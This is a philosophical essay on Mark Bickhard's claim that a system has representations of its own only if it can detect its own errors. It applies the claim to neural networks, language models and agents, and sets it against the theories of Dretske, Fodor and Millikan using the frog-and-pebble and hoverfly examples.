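# Detecting one's own errors as a condition for having norms of one's own: Bickhard's test and AI systems

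## What it means for a system to have norms of its own

A clock that stopped last night at ten past four is wrong this morning by its owner's standard. She wants the hands to match the hour, and she can see from her phone that they don't. If she decides to keep the clock as an ornament, it is no longer in error, though the clock itself hasn't changed. Now suppose she climbs a dark staircase, believing there is one more stair, and her foot drops through empty air to the landing. She was wrong too, but she discovered the error herself, without anyone comparing her belief with the staircase.

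In philosophy, a *norm* is a standard by which something counts as correct or incorrect, or as a success or a failure. The word has no moral meaning here. "A heart should pump blood" and "a map of Leeds should put the station where the station is" both state norms. A clock should show the right time, but only because people made it to do that and still use it that way, so its normativity is *derived*. A system has *intrinsic normativity* when it has norms that hold for the system itself, and not only for those who design, use or observe it. A system here can be a bacterium, a person, a robot or a computer program.

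Truth is one such standard, and it applies to representations. A *representation* is a state or process that presents the world as being some way, and so can be true or false. Its *content* is the way it presents the world as being, which determines what would make it true. On the staircase, the content is roughly that there is another stair within reach of her foot. *Misrepresentation* is representation with false content. A blank sheet of paper doesn't misrepresent Leeds, because it doesn't represent Leeds at all. The hands of the stopped clock misrepresent the hour, but to the woman who reads them, not to the clock. Under what conditions does a state represent something to the system whose state it is?

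### Bickhard's condition

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, holds that nothing represents the world for a system unless the system itself can detect when its representations are wrong. If only an outsider could identify the error, by comparing the system's states with the world, then the representation and the standard of correctness exist for that outsider.

In *Interaction and Representation* (1999), Bickhard calls this criterion "system detectable error". A state can represent something for a system only if it can be right for that system, because to represent is to be capable of truth. And it can be right for the system only if it could also have been wrong for the system. So a state that could never be wrong for the system represents nothing for it. Bickhard counts an error as an error for the system only if the system can detect it through its own processing.

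Many philosophers of mind accept that a representation must be capable of error. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, the three whom Bickhard discusses most, each tried to explain how a state inside an organism could be false. Bickhard sets a stronger requirement, that the system be able to detect its own errors. An *observer-detectable error* is one that only someone with independent knowledge of both the system and the world can identify, as the owner does with her clock. A *system-detectable error* is one that the system making it can register through its own processing, as the woman does on the stairs.

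Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, requires only that a system be able to detect its errors "however fallibly and occasionally". If the woman had turned back just before the top, she would not have noticed that her belief was false, but she could have discovered this by taking one more step. The system also does not have to work out what is true. According to Bickhard, a failed action shows that at least one thing it presupposed was false, but it may not show which one. The woman may have miscounted the stairs, or she may be in the wrong stairwell.

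A system that cannot detect its own errors cannot use them to guide its behaviour, and Bickhard thinks it cannot learn either. He says that whatever looks like learning in such a system was there in advance or was put there by a designer.

He offers no checklist for particular cases, but the condition divides naturally into four questions:

1. Does the system anticipate an outcome?
2. Does it register a mismatch when that outcome fails to arrive?
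3. Does the mismatch guide what it does next?
4. Is the standard its own?

The answer to every question is yes for the woman on the stairs and no for the stopped clock. The woman expected something solid under her foot, felt that nothing was there, and caught her balance, all by a standard that nobody had to supply for her.

A radio-controlled clock is a harder case, because it registers a mismatch and acts on it. Each night it picks up a broadcast time signal and moves its hands if they differ from the signal. But engineers decided that the broadcast counts as the right time. If the transmitter were an hour out, the clock would set itself an hour wrong and then register no mismatch.

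The hardest of the four questions to settle is whether the standard is the system's own, partly because Bickhard explains ownership in different ways. In some papers he appeals to a system's goals, and in others to the way a living thing keeps itself in existence.

### Who Bickhard is, and where he states the condition

Bickhard came to the subject indirectly. His *Vita* (2016) lists degrees in mathematics and statistics, a doctorate in human development from the University of Chicago in 1973, fourteen years of computer programming, and a private psychotherapy practice. He taught educational psychology at the University of Texas at Austin, then moved to Lehigh in 1990 as Henry R. Luce Professor in Cognitive Robotics and the Philosophy of Knowledge. On *Mark Bickhard's Home Page*, he calls the title fancy and says he is not responsible for it.

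Bickhard's first book, *Cognition, Convention, and Communication*, appeared in 1980, and his later papers cite it for several parts of his theory of representation as well as for his account of language. By 1991 he was drawing the distinction on which the condition rests. *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, a short article from that year, remarks that if a state is simply wrong, any observer can determine this, but that this yields meaning only for the observer, not for the system. The system's states must be able to be wrong from the system's own point of view.

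Bickhard then used the distinction to criticize the research of the day in two longer works. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), he called representational content the central barrier to both cognitive science and artificial intelligence. He wrote that nobody working from the prevailing understanding of representation could explain it in animals or build machines that genuinely had it. In their 1995 book, *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, Bickhard and the computer scientist Loren Terveen traced the troubles of both fields to a single conceptual flaw.

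Bickhard calls this flaw *encodingism*, the view that representation fundamentally consists of codes or correspondences between inner states and things in the world. He accepts that codes exist and are useful, but denies that representation can start with them, since a code such as Morse only passes on content that somebody already has.

Bickhard states the condition most directly in his 1999 article *Interaction and Representation* and most fully in *The interactivist model*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2009. In the 2009 article, he sets out five requirements for any theory of representation and lists system-detectable error first. He also places the condition within a larger theory, *interactivism*, which holds that representation is fundamentally the anticipation of how interactions with the environment will turn out. The same article contains his account of how norms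 could arise in a physical world.

In *The Whole Person*, reviewed by Lundh (2025), Bickhard still counts the encoding view among the basic mistakes of Western thought about the mind.

### Bickhard does not exclude machines

Bickhard allows that a machine could have norms of its own. His 1991 article is titled as a guide to building a machine that would pass his test. This machine pursues a goal, picks a strategy based on what it has detected, and registers a failure when the strategy does not reach the goal. Bickhard adds that the principles are easy to design and build, at least in theory, though he expects any interesting example to be quite complex.

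Bickhard does rule out some ways of building machines. In his 1998 conference paper *Robots and Representations*, he says that his kind of representation cannot exist in standard symbol-manipulating programs, which apply rules to coded expressions, or in standard connectionist ones. ("Connectionist" was then the usual word for networks of simple units trained on examples.) He writes that this kind of representation "arises naturally" in robots.

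Unlike a program that only processes its inputs, a robot affects its own next input by changing its surroundings. It can therefore be set to enter a certain internal state and then fail to enter it. Bickhard was still making this point years later, when Faggella (2015), in *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, quoted him calling robots "a prime example" of systems that interact with the world rather than just process input from it.

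A trained network that fails Bickhard's condition on its own could still be a working part of a larger system that meets it. The network sorts its inputs into classes, and Bickhard grants that a system needs some such sorting before it can anticipate anything useful. He denies only that the sorting is already representation for the network.

Bickhard's verdict on networks dates from the 1990s and concerns networks that did little except sort patterns. Engineers now use networks in arrangements he was not discussing, so the error-detection condition needs to be applied to each arrangement separately.

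### The machines in question

A *neural network* is a program that uses many simple units to turn numbers into other numbers. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. These weights, which nobody sets by hand, largely determine what the network does.

Engineers find a network's weights by *training*. In the simplest case, they run the network on many examples and compute the *loss*, a number that measures how far its output is from a target. An automatic procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times.

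*Deployment* is the period after training, when people use the finished network. Its weights then usually stay fixed, so a network that misreads a photograph on Tuesday will misread it in the same way on Wednesday unless somebody trains it again. Whether a network can detect its own errors may therefore depend on whether it is in training or in deployment.

A *language model* is a neural network that engineers train on a very large body of writing to predict the next fragment of a text. Further training shapes it to answer questions and follow instructions. It produces an answer one fragment at a time, adding each fragment to the input from which it computes the next. By default, it receives no input other than this text. If it gives the wrong year for a battle, no part of the process checks that year against the actual date, or even against the date in an encyclopaedia.

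AI engineers use the word *agent* for a program, now usually built around a language model, whose output leads to action. The model produces text, such as a command to open a file, a surrounding program carries out the command, and the result returns to the model as new input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it, and it gives the agent more contact with its surroundings than a language model has on its own. Bickhard uses "agent" more loosely, for anything that acts in and with its environment to maintain itself, even a bacterium. Calling software an agent in the engineers' sense therefore does not establish whether it is one in Bickhard's.

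A *verifier* is a procedure outside the model that accepts or rejects the model's output. Programmers write test suites, which run a piece of code and compare its results with the results it should give. A proof checker examines each step of a formal proof and rejects any that the rules of logic do not allow. When engineers use a verifier during training, a rejection can affect how the model's weights change. In deployment, the agent can receive the rejection as a message, which may change its next attempt.

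Software connected to a verifier can do something that looks much like what happened on the stairs. A coding agent writes a program, runs the tests, gets a report that two failed, and rewrites the faulty lines without a person watching. But someone wrote or requested those tests, and someone wanted the program. Do systems that check their own work this way meet Bickhard's condition, or are the errors they catch errors only by the standards of the people who built and use them?

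## Morse code: why Bickhard denies that codes can be the basis of representation

In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter "S" and three dashes for "O". The code lets people send written messages over a telegraph wire, which can carry short and long pulses but not printed letters. Bickhard uses Morse as his model of an *encoding*, a representation that stands in for another representation. The dots change the form of the message but add nothing to its content. They represent "S" only because somebody paired them with a letter that people could already read. If Morse's table had paired them with "T", they would represent "T".

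Bickhard says the dots in Morse code *borrow* their content. Computers use bit patterns as stand-ins for much the same reason telegraphists used dots, since circuits can store and rearrange them far faster than anyone could handle characters on paper. Bickhard objects only to encodingism, the view that every representation is a code, including those from which other codes borrow their content.

### Three descriptions of a code

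Few theorists of the mind compare thoughts with telegraphy. They more often discuss a state's content or what it corresponds to in the world. Bickhard therefore describes an encoding in three ways: as a stand-in, as something with known content, and as something in a known correspondence. He argues that all three describe stand-ins.

A small cross on a map represents a church for a walker because she knows that it does. The cross stands in for her own idea of a church, which supplies the known content. This relation is harder to see than the one in Morse code because one end of it is in her mind, whereas a printed Morse table shows both the dots and the letter. Similarly, a programmer who decides that a variable will represent temperature gives it the content she already attaches to the word "temperature".

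Correspondence can exist without anyone's decision, but Bickhard denies that it is enough for representation. The number of rings in a trunk corresponded to the age of the tree long before anyone counted rings, and on his view the rings represented nothing during that time. A forester who discovers the correspondence can use ninety rings to stand in for ninety years, but only if she already has some idea of ninety years.

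He says the same about the senses. Psychologists often describe the eye as "transducing" light into codes for what is in front of it. Strictly, transduction is the conversion of energy from one form into another, which explains why nerve activity varies with the light but not how that activity could mean anything to the animal. Many philosophers would dispute this because they think a correspondence can have content before anyone discovers it.

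### The incoherence argument

A code can borrow from another code. If a computer stores a Morse message, its bits stand in for dots, and the dots stand in for letters. Bickhard argues that this borrowing has to end somewhere, and that encodingism cannot say where:

1. A code has content only by borrowing it from something that already represents.
2. Codes can borrow from other codes, but not without end. There must be a ground level of representations that do not borrow.
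3. Suppose that the ground level also consists of codes, as encodingism requires, and call one of them "X".
4. "X" cannot get its content from another representation, or it would not be at the ground level. It would have to supply its own content.
5. But then "X" represents only whatever "X" represents, which gives it no content at all.
6. So "X" is not a code, contrary to the supposition. Representation cannot consist of codes at the ground level.

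Anyone who knows what fuel is can use a codebook entry that reads "FALCON means fuel". But if the compiler may not refer to any other representation, the best possible entry is "FALCON means whatever FALCON means", which nobody could use.

### What would follow if there were only codes

Bickhard thinks several old puzzles about the mind come from this one mistake. One is the *empty symbol problem*, which is to explain how the symbols in a program could mean anything to the program. Suppose a program for a vet's surgery contains the symbol "dog". If the programmer replaces every occurrence with "g0417", the program will run exactly as before, but people reading the code will lose the clue to what the symbol means.

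Another puzzle is that a single state corresponds to too many things. Activity in the retina corresponds to the edges and surfaces in front of the eye, but also to patterns of light, quantum events in the retinal cells, and the behavior of electrons in the objects' surfaces. If correspondence makes a state a representation, which of these does the state represent? The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, discusses the similar case of heart cells, whose firing rate varies with running speed, though hardly anyone would say that the heart represents that speed.

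One possible solution is to look at what the animal does next. If it reaches for surfaces and never for electrons, perhaps its retinal activity represents surfaces. Others ask which correspondence helped the animal's ancestors survive. Bickhard replies that such facts may show an observer which correspondence matters to the animal, but they give the animal no knowledge of any of the correspondences. Its behaviour could select the right representation only if all the candidates were already representations for the animal.

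Encodingism also can't explain how the first representation arose. Presumably there was a time when nothing in the universe represented anything, and a code that appeared then would have had no existing representation to borrow its meaning from. The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw part of this difficulty when he argued that learning cannot produce new basic concepts. He concluded that people must be born with them. Bickhard answers that innateness only moves the problem to evolution, which can't solve it either, because the obstacle is logical. The psychologist Jean Piaget had made the related point that people can't come to know the world by copying it, because they would already have to know it to make the copy.

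The oldest of these puzzles is how a system could check whether its codes are correct. It would have to compare each code with the thing that code represents. But if codes are its only access to the world, it can compare them only with other codes. Testing a code's consequences doesn't help, because the system would have to observe those through codes too. Sceptics have long used this circle to argue that nobody has grounds for trusting any representation of the world. Bickhard accepts the reasoning, but only for codes. Since he finds the sceptics' conclusion absurd, he infers that our basic representations are not codes.

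If Bickhard is right about the circle, a system that had only codes could never detect its own errors. But the circle may not rule out all error detection. A navigator with two compasses can't check either one against north itself, but if they differ by ten degrees, she knows that at least one is wrong. A system with two codes that arise independently could detect a disagreement in the same way, and he requires only that error detection be fallible and occasional.

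He could reply that the navigator already takes both needles to be pointing north, so their disagreement counts as an error for her. A system that merely held two different numbers would have no reason to treat them as readings of the same thing. This reply is fair, but it replaces the objection that the system checks codes against codes with the objection that it does not treat them as being about anything.

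### Why training does not help

Neural networks seem to avoid this problem, because nobody writes a table that pairs their inner states with things in the world. Suppose that engineers train a network on labelled photographs until pictures of dogs reliably produce one pattern of activity and pictures of cats another. The network now seems to represent dogs, which it did not do before training.

Bickhard agrees that training has produced something new, but says it is only a correspondence between the network's activity and the presence of dogs. Nothing in the network registers that this correspondence exists or what the activity corresponds to. The engineers know both, because they chose the photographs and can recognise a dog. If they accidentally swapped the two labels on the display, they would see "cat" under every dog, but the network would go through exactly the same states as before.

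The swapped labels show that the word on the display gets its meaning from the people who read it, but not that the pattern of activity means nothing. Someone who thinks correspondences can have content will say the pattern still represents dogs, whatever the display shows, because it responds to dogs. Training might even give it the function of responding to dogs, depending on how training works.

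### Can a correspondence have content that nobody knows about?

Fred Dretske, Fodor and Ruth Millikan each tried to explain content by facts about what inner states carry information about, what they causally depend on, or what they are for. On such theories, a correspondence can have content without anyone knowing about it. For example, a migrating bird might have a nerve cell whose activity varies with the direction of magnetic north, and have it because its ancestors used such cells to navigate. A theorist of this kind can say that the cell's activity represents north even if no bird or biologist has ever noticed the connection.

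This reply challenges the fourth step of the incoherence argument, according to which a code that cannot borrow its content would have to supply it. The cell neither borrows nor supplies its content, because it gets that content from its causal history, which is not itself a representation. Bickhard cannot object that content never arises from facts that are not representations, since he believes that all representation first arose from things that represented nothing.

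Bickhard's first answer is that "correspondences are cheap". Every law of nature produces endless correlations, so being correlated with something can't be enough to represent it. He finds correlation confused with representation in a 1981 paper by Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They start from the reasonable claim that the visual system must have states that vary with the light, and conclude that it must encode "that the light is so-and-so". Bickhard calls this a non sequitur, and on his account of their reasoning it is one, since a state can vary with the light without representing anything about it. But the theorist with the bird has already agreed that correlation is not enough, and has added a history and a function as further requirements.

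Bickhard's second answer is that an observer makes all these additions from outside. The observer studies the bird, picks out the relevant correspondence and describes it, while the bird knows nothing about it. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the content exists only for the observer. A biologist who finds out what the cell is for has discovered something that was already the case. Bickhard himself wants the functions of an animal's organs to be facts that hold whatever any observer thinks. To reach his conclusion, he has to add that content must be available to the system that has it. His opponents deny this, so on its own the second answer begs the question.

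A dispute in neuroscience may offer an independent reason to accept the addition. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), Brette argued that talk of neurons "encoding" features of the world is not a sound basis for theories of how the brain works. In their commentary, *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor* (2019), Mirski and Bickhard extended the criticism to every model of cognition that relies on codes. In a passage that Brette quotes in his reply, they say that a code needs an interpreter who already represents the code, the thing it stands for and the relation between them. If the interpreter's knowledge also consists of codes, those codes need another interpreter, which leads to "an infinite regress of interpretive homunculi", or little readers inside the head.

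Brette's discussion of sensory adaptation shows that such a reader would have to know how the code changes over time. Many sensory neurons fire less and less when a stimulus stays the same, so the same firing rate can correspond to different stimulus strengths at different times. An experimenter who controls the stimulus can work out how the code has shifted. The rest of the brain has no separate access to the stimulus, so anyone who says that it "decodes" the signal has to explain how it keeps track of these shifts.

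This is a good argument against theories that need a reader, including those that say the brain decodes its own activity. But some correspondences have effects without a reader. In the genetic code, a group of three chemical units in a gene corresponds to a particular building block of a protein, and the cell makes the protein without anyone interpreting the code. In his 1991 article, Bickhard says that genes "encode" proteins only in a metaphorical sense, because the process is one of control and represents nothing. He and his opponents agree that a correspondence can have effects without being interpreted, but they disagree about whether it can then have content.

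Bickhard gives a better reason for the addition in the same article. He argues that a state represents something for a system only through the way the system uses it, and that no state can supply its own use. This is plausible, and it doesn't require the system to know any theory about its own states. But the bird seems to meet this condition, because it steers by its cell. Bickhard also requires that the state could be wrong from the system's own point of view. The bird may fail this second condition, because if a magnet misled it, it might never register that it had flown the wrong way.

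Bickhard's case against unread correspondences therefore depends on his requirement that a system be able to detect errors in its own representations. The Morse code example can't establish that requirement. It shows that some representation must get its content without borrowing it from another representation, but leaves open whether the system must be able to detect that representation's errors.

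### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also thinks a program's symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them. In 1990 he introduced the term *symbol grounding problem* for the problem of giving the symbols meaning for the system itself. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up any symbol leads only to more symbols.

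Harnad's solution is to connect the most basic symbols to the senses. A system would form images of what its sensors pick up and use detectors, some of them learned, to sort those images into categories. Once it can pick out horses and stripes, it can ground "zebra" by combining the two, without ever seeing a zebra.

Bickhard thinks that Harnad saw the problem but wrongly confined it to symbols. An image that varies smoothly with the scene is just as much a correspondence as a symbol is. Bickhard argues that the system would still have to know what the image corresponds to, which it could know only if it could already represent that thing.

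In a robot built to Harnad's plan, the robot's own sensors would connect "horse" with horses, so the connection would no longer depend on a programmer reading the word. This may be most of what grounding requires if correspondences can have content that nobody knows about, but if they can't, the robot's detectors lack content just as its symbols did. On Bickhard's test, it would matter whether the robot could ever find out that it had called a donkey a horse.

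### Language models and the demand for grounding

The grounding problem has returned with language models. Critics such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that these models have learned the forms of language without its meaning. Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, use ideas from Bickhard's interactivism against these critics.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills argue that the criticism depends on separating forms, such as written words, from their meanings, so that an outside interpreter has to join the two. They reject this separation and treat a word as an indicator of what speakers can do next. A greeting, for example, invites a greeting in return. On this account, words don't first exist as empty forms that then have to be attached to objects.

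They say that a language model learns how a text constrains its own continuation, and through this learns part of how a community of speakers understands the world. They credit such models with conceptual abilities, "however defective", and find it implausible that the models only simulate them. They also point out that models trained on both images and text can apply what they have learned across the two without a separate procedure for linking words to things. They consider an AI system's agency a matter of degree, which depends partly on how people use the system and what those people contribute.

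Their objection to the critics is strong for anyone who accepts Bickhard's argument. If a correspondence between inner states and objects doesn't amount to representation, then critics can't fault a language model merely for lacking such correspondences. Adding a camera would supply more of them but wouldn't answer Bickhard's objection.

The positive claim is harder to defend on Bickhard's terms. Gregoromichelaki and Mills infer that models have conceptual abilities because the models apply what they have learned appropriately to users' tasks. But users can judge what is appropriate, just as the engineers could judge whether the network had recognised a dog. Bickhard would also want to know whether the model can detect that a reply has gone wrong.

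Gregoromichelaki and Mills themselves note a limitation of systems such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, which, once trained, adapt only temporarily, within the limited stretch of text they can take in at once. People, by contrast, go on learning as they talk, and can work out with each other what their words mean. If a listener looks puzzled, a speaker can realize she has used the wrong word, choose a better one, and remember it the next day.

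## The frog and the pebble: errors an observer sees and errors the animal can detect

A frog snaps at a passing fly, and may also snap at a small pebble flicked past it. Most people would say that the frog mistook the pebble for a fly, which implies that some state in the frog falsely represented a fly. But pebbles produce this state just as flies do, so one could also say that it means "fly or pebble" and that the frog was right both times.

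Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, after the logician's word for a statement that joins alternatives with "or". It arises for any theory on which a state represents whatever it corresponds to. When something new sets off the state, the state corresponds to that thing too, so it is never false. Some theorists add a function or a history to correspondence, largely to avoid this result.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the correspondence exactly. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and lower without it. A fuel gauge that can read half full when the tank is empty does not carry the information that there is fuel in the tank. Information therefore cannot be false, and Dretske compares "false information" to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. If pebbles sometimes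 produce the frog's state, that state carries at best the information that a fly or a pebble is there. To count the frog's snap at a pebble as a mistake, Dretske needs a reason why the state should have carried information about flies alone.

### Three ways to make the snap a mistake

Dretske finds the reason in learning. Suppose a young bird pecks at many things and finds food when it pecks at beetles. A certain brain state occurs when a beetle is in front of it. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises the account, such a state comes to cause the behaviour because of what it indicates, and indicating that thing then becomes its function. If a glass bead later sets off the state, the state has failed at its function, and Dretske counts such failures as false beliefs.

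The state's function depends largely on what set it off while the bird was learning. If beads had often done so, the state would have indicated only that a beetle or a bead was there, and it is hard to see how it could have acquired a more specific function. The account applies to the frog only to the extent that the frog has learned what to snap at.

Fodor relies on what would happen in other circumstances, not on the past. Bickhard illustrates Fodor's proposal with a mental symbol, COW, which cows normally set off but a horse can set off on a dark night. Horses would not set off the symbol if cows did not, but cows would set it off even if horses never did. Fodor calls this one-way dependence of false uses on true ones *asymmetric dependence*. On his proposal, this is why COW means "cow" and not "cow or horse on a dark night".

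The frog fits this proposal less well. Suppose it snaps at anything small, dark and moving. A change in its eyes that stopped it responding to flies would also stop it responding to pebbles, and the reverse seems true too. If so, the dependence is not asymmetric, and Fodor's test gives no reason to call the response to the pebble an error. The frog's state would represent small dark moving things, including the pebble.

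In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) looks to evolution, using the example of male hoverflies, which hover in one spot and dart after passing females. They also dart after pebbles and distant birds. A male sets a course to intercept his target rather than turning towards it, and he works out the turn from where the target's image falls on his retina and how fast the image is moving. The turn is right for something the size of a female cruising at about eight metres a second, but he follows the same rule for dried peas and flying blocks of wood.

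Millikan holds that the male has a biological purpose to conform to this rule, although he almost certainly has no inner representation of it. The mechanism that produces his turns spread partly because it made males conform to the rule, which led them to females. His darting may also attract predators, but that did not help the mechanism spread, so attracting predators is not part of the purpose.

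Millikan writes in another paper that purpose in this sense, or *proper function*, depends on a thing's history and not merely on its present abilities. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a frog's state may have the function of occurring when there is a fly, even when a pebble sets it off. Bickhard grants that Millikan can account for error in this sense, because on her theory the past determines the state's content, whatever is in front of the animal now.

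It is harder to say which content the past determines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out a rival hypothesis, that the signal from the frog's eye means "black spot" rather than "fly". Flies look like black spots, so snapping at black spots fed the frog's ancestors, and evolution could have favoured a signal with either meaning for the same reason. If the signal means "black spot", it was true of the pebble.

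One way to choose between them is to look at what the animal does with the state. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. A call is true when the behaviour it prompts would help the monkey survive, so the call that sends monkeys into trees is true when a leopard is present. By the same principle, the frog's state would be true when swallowing the thing is good for the frog. The state would then be in error when the thing is a pebble, though the principle also suggests that the state means "food" and not "fly".

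### Bickhard's objection

Suppose that one of these theories succeeds and the frog's state is false when it snaps at the pebble. Who could find this out? A biologist could, if she had studied the ancestry of frogs and had also seen the pebble. But the frog knows nothing of its ancestry, and it cannot work out whether pebbles would still set off its state if flies did not. Bickhard concludes that these theories at best describe an error for an observer, who has her own access both to the frog's states and to what is in the pond. In this respect, the frog is like the stopped clock, whose owner had to look at her phone. With his error-detection condition as its first three premises, the argument runs as follows:

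1. A state represents something for a system only if it can be true or false for that system.
2. Only what can be in error for a system can be "not in error" for it. So a state that represents something for a system must be able to be in error for it.
3. A state can be in error for a system only if the system can detect such errors, at least sometimes.
4. If dependence or history fixes a state's content, the system can detect an error only by comparing that dependence or history with what is now in front of it.
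5. No animal or machine can make this comparison.
6. So, if dependence or history fixes a state's content, the state represents nothing for the system.

Bickhard gives two reasons for the fifth premise. First, the frog has no access to the facts that determine what its state is supposed to represent. Second, as in the sceptics' circle, even a frog with that access would have to find out what was in front of it without relying on the state, which is its means of finding out.

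Few of Bickhard's opponents need to reject the second premise, since calling a state correct has little point if nothing could have made it incorrect. The fourth premise is more doubtful, because the facts that make something an error need not be the facts that reveal it. A man can discover that his milk is off by tasting it, without knowing what makes milk go off. Similarly, if the frog's ancestry gives its state the content "food", the frog might still detect the error by tasting the pebble, without consulting its ancestry.

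Bickhard could answer that a frog can detect an error from an odd taste only if it expected a different one. That seems right, but it is a reason to add expectations to Millikan's theory, not to remove its appeal to history.

He also takes the point about access too far in criticising Dretske. On Dretske's account, a state comes to cause behaviour because of what it indicates. Bickhard objects that this "because" cannot be causal, since the animal has no access to the correlation between the state and what it indicates. But the correlation affects the young bird's brain whether or not the bird knows about it. Pecking produces food when there is a beetle, and over many successful pecks the food strengthens the link between the state and the pecking.

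### The poison molecule

In a separate argument against Fodor, Bickhard considers a single cell. A transmitter, a molecule that carries a signal between cells, binds to a receptor in the cell's surface and sets off activity inside. According to Bickhard, this activity has a function but represents nothing for the cell, even though it corresponds to whatever released the transmitter.

A poison whose molecules mimic the transmitter can set off the same activity. It can do this only because the transmitter can, whereas the transmitter would work just as well if the poison did not exist. This is asymmetric dependence, with the transmitter in place of the cow and the poison in place of the horse. Yet it would be odd to say that the cell has a false belief about which molecule has docked, when at most it has malfunctioned.

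The example shows that asymmetric dependence is not enough to make a state a representation. Fodor can accept this, because he assumes that the mind contains language-like symbols and asks only what gives each symbol its content. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, separates the question of what makes something a representation from the question of what determines what a representation represents. Fodor's proposal could answer the second question, explaining why COW means "cow", even if it cannot explain why COW is a symbol and the cell's activity is not.

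That difference still needs an explanation. Bickhard proposes the ability to detect errors, but the example also fits another explanation, since COW can combine with other symbols to form a thought, such as that the cow is in the wrong field, and the cell's activity can't.

### Does an error for the frog have to be one it can detect?

Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise, in which Bickhard moves from "error for the system" to "error that the system can detect". In an ordinary sense, an animal can make an error that it cannot detect. Suppose sheep graze on a plant whose poison they cannot taste, and it kills them weeks later, when nothing in a sheep could connect the illness with the plant. The sheep cannot detect their error, but eating the plant is still a failure by the standard of staying alive, which nobody had to supply for them. Bickhard should agree that it is a failure,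 since he explains functions by what keeps an organism in existence.

Bickhard would probably reply that the sheep's failure is only functional, like the cell's, and that a false representation requires more. His opponents can agree but deny that the further requirement is detection. They would say that the sheep wrongly represented the plant as food. The words "for the system" do not settle this, because they can mean either that a failure matters to the system or that the system can discover it.

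On *externalist* theories like Millikan's, what a system represents depends partly on facts outside its present state, including facts about its past. Externalists reply to Bickhard that a system need not have access to whatever fixes the content of its representations.

Millikan supports this with a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose a girl has only ever added numbers below 57, and someone asks her for 68 plus 57. She ought to say 125, because by "plus" she means addition. But her past sums also fit a rule that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 for everything else. What makes it true that she was following the rule for addition? If she has given herself an instruction, it too can be read in more than one way, and so can any instruction for reading it. Millikan concludes that our most basic purposes cannot be ones that we represent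 to ourselves. She thinks they are biological purposes, like the hoverfly's.

Bickhard is closer to this view than his criticism suggests. He also holds that the conditions for a basic representation to be true are not represented. On his view, an animal's action presupposes these conditions, and their failure to hold must make a difference inside the animal.

Millikan also agrees with Kripke that the girl's disposition to correct her mistakes can't be what makes her mean addition, since people sometimes "correct" a right answer into a wrong one. This point is more awkward for Bickhard. A frog might likewise spit out a nourishing fly because it tastes odd, and something more than the frog's reaction must determine whether the mistake was snapping at the fly or spitting it out. Bickhard can answer that the frog expected a certain taste and didn't get it, so its expectation was false even though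 the fly was nourishing. But then the expectation was about taste rather than nourishment.

Bickhard's best answer to the externalists is that a system can't learn from errors it can't detect. Suppose the frog's state is false whenever a pebble triggers it, but its being false never changes anything in the frog. An observer could then leave the word "false" out of her description and still predict every snap. People and many other animals do change what they do after a mistake, so a theory of representation ought to explain how their mistakes can affect them.

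Some externalists accept much of this. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, hold that content depends partly on facts outside the agent, but they also argue that learning from mistakes requires at least rudimentary representation. They explain an agent's learning to reach its goals more often by the growing accuracy of its representations. They describe a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has taken away. The search fails, but it was sensible given that the dog misrepresented where the bone was.

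They also distinguish systems that adjust by simple negative feedback, which need not be sensitive to what their states represent, from more complex ones that can monitor the accuracy of an internal model by checking it against several sources of feedback. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* defends a similar idea, which it calls coherence checking. If the mechanism that represents is connected to one that detects errors, whether the representation is true or false can make a causal difference. That would give Bickhard the effect he wants, while history would still determine the content.

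Externalists can therefore grant that learning requires detectable errors while denying that representation does. Bickhard needs the stronger claim that a state is not a representation for a system if the system could never detect errors in it. *Error detection is not necessary for representation* calls this kind of condition unmotivated and also raises an objection from visual illusions. Calling it unmotivated seems too harsh, because the connection with learning is a reason to propose the condition, though it doesn't prove it. It remains open whether an animal that can do nothing about its false states still misrepresents the world, or whether "false" is only an observer's description of those states.

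### Macbeth's dagger

Fodor doesn't mention error detection in his theory, but he once used it to distinguish people from frogs. In a passage that Bielecka and Miłkowski quote, he says that Macbeth sometimes startles when there only appears to be a dagger, though mostly he startles only when one is there. Fodor says that he and Macbeth both make mistakes but are "both in a position to recover". Frogs, he says, have no way to tell flies from bee-bees (air-gun pellets). In the play, Macbeth reaches for the dagger and finds that he can't take hold of it, like someone who puts a foot down where there is no stair.

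Bielecka and Miłkowski read Fodor as treating the ability to detect an error as evidence that a particular content is part of a person's psychology. Macbeth can discover that there was no dagger, which is a reason to think he represented a dagger rather than "a dagger or something that looks like one". On this view, Bickhard is right that error detection bears on content, and people and frogs may differ in this respect.

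But something can be evidence for a thing without being required for it. Smoke is evidence of fire, though some fires give off no smoke. Fodor could also use the remark to argue that the frog makes no mistake. If it can't tell flies from pellets, its state may represent only what they have in common, as asymmetric dependence also seemed to imply.

### What the frog could find out

A frog that cannot tell a fly from a pebble by sight might still notice the difference afterwards. The pebble is hard, doesn't taste like a fly, and provides no food. Biologists would have to determine whether the frog registers any of this as a failure. Bielecka and Miłkowski say only that, if Fodor is right about frogs, they may be unable to detect failures with the things they snap at.

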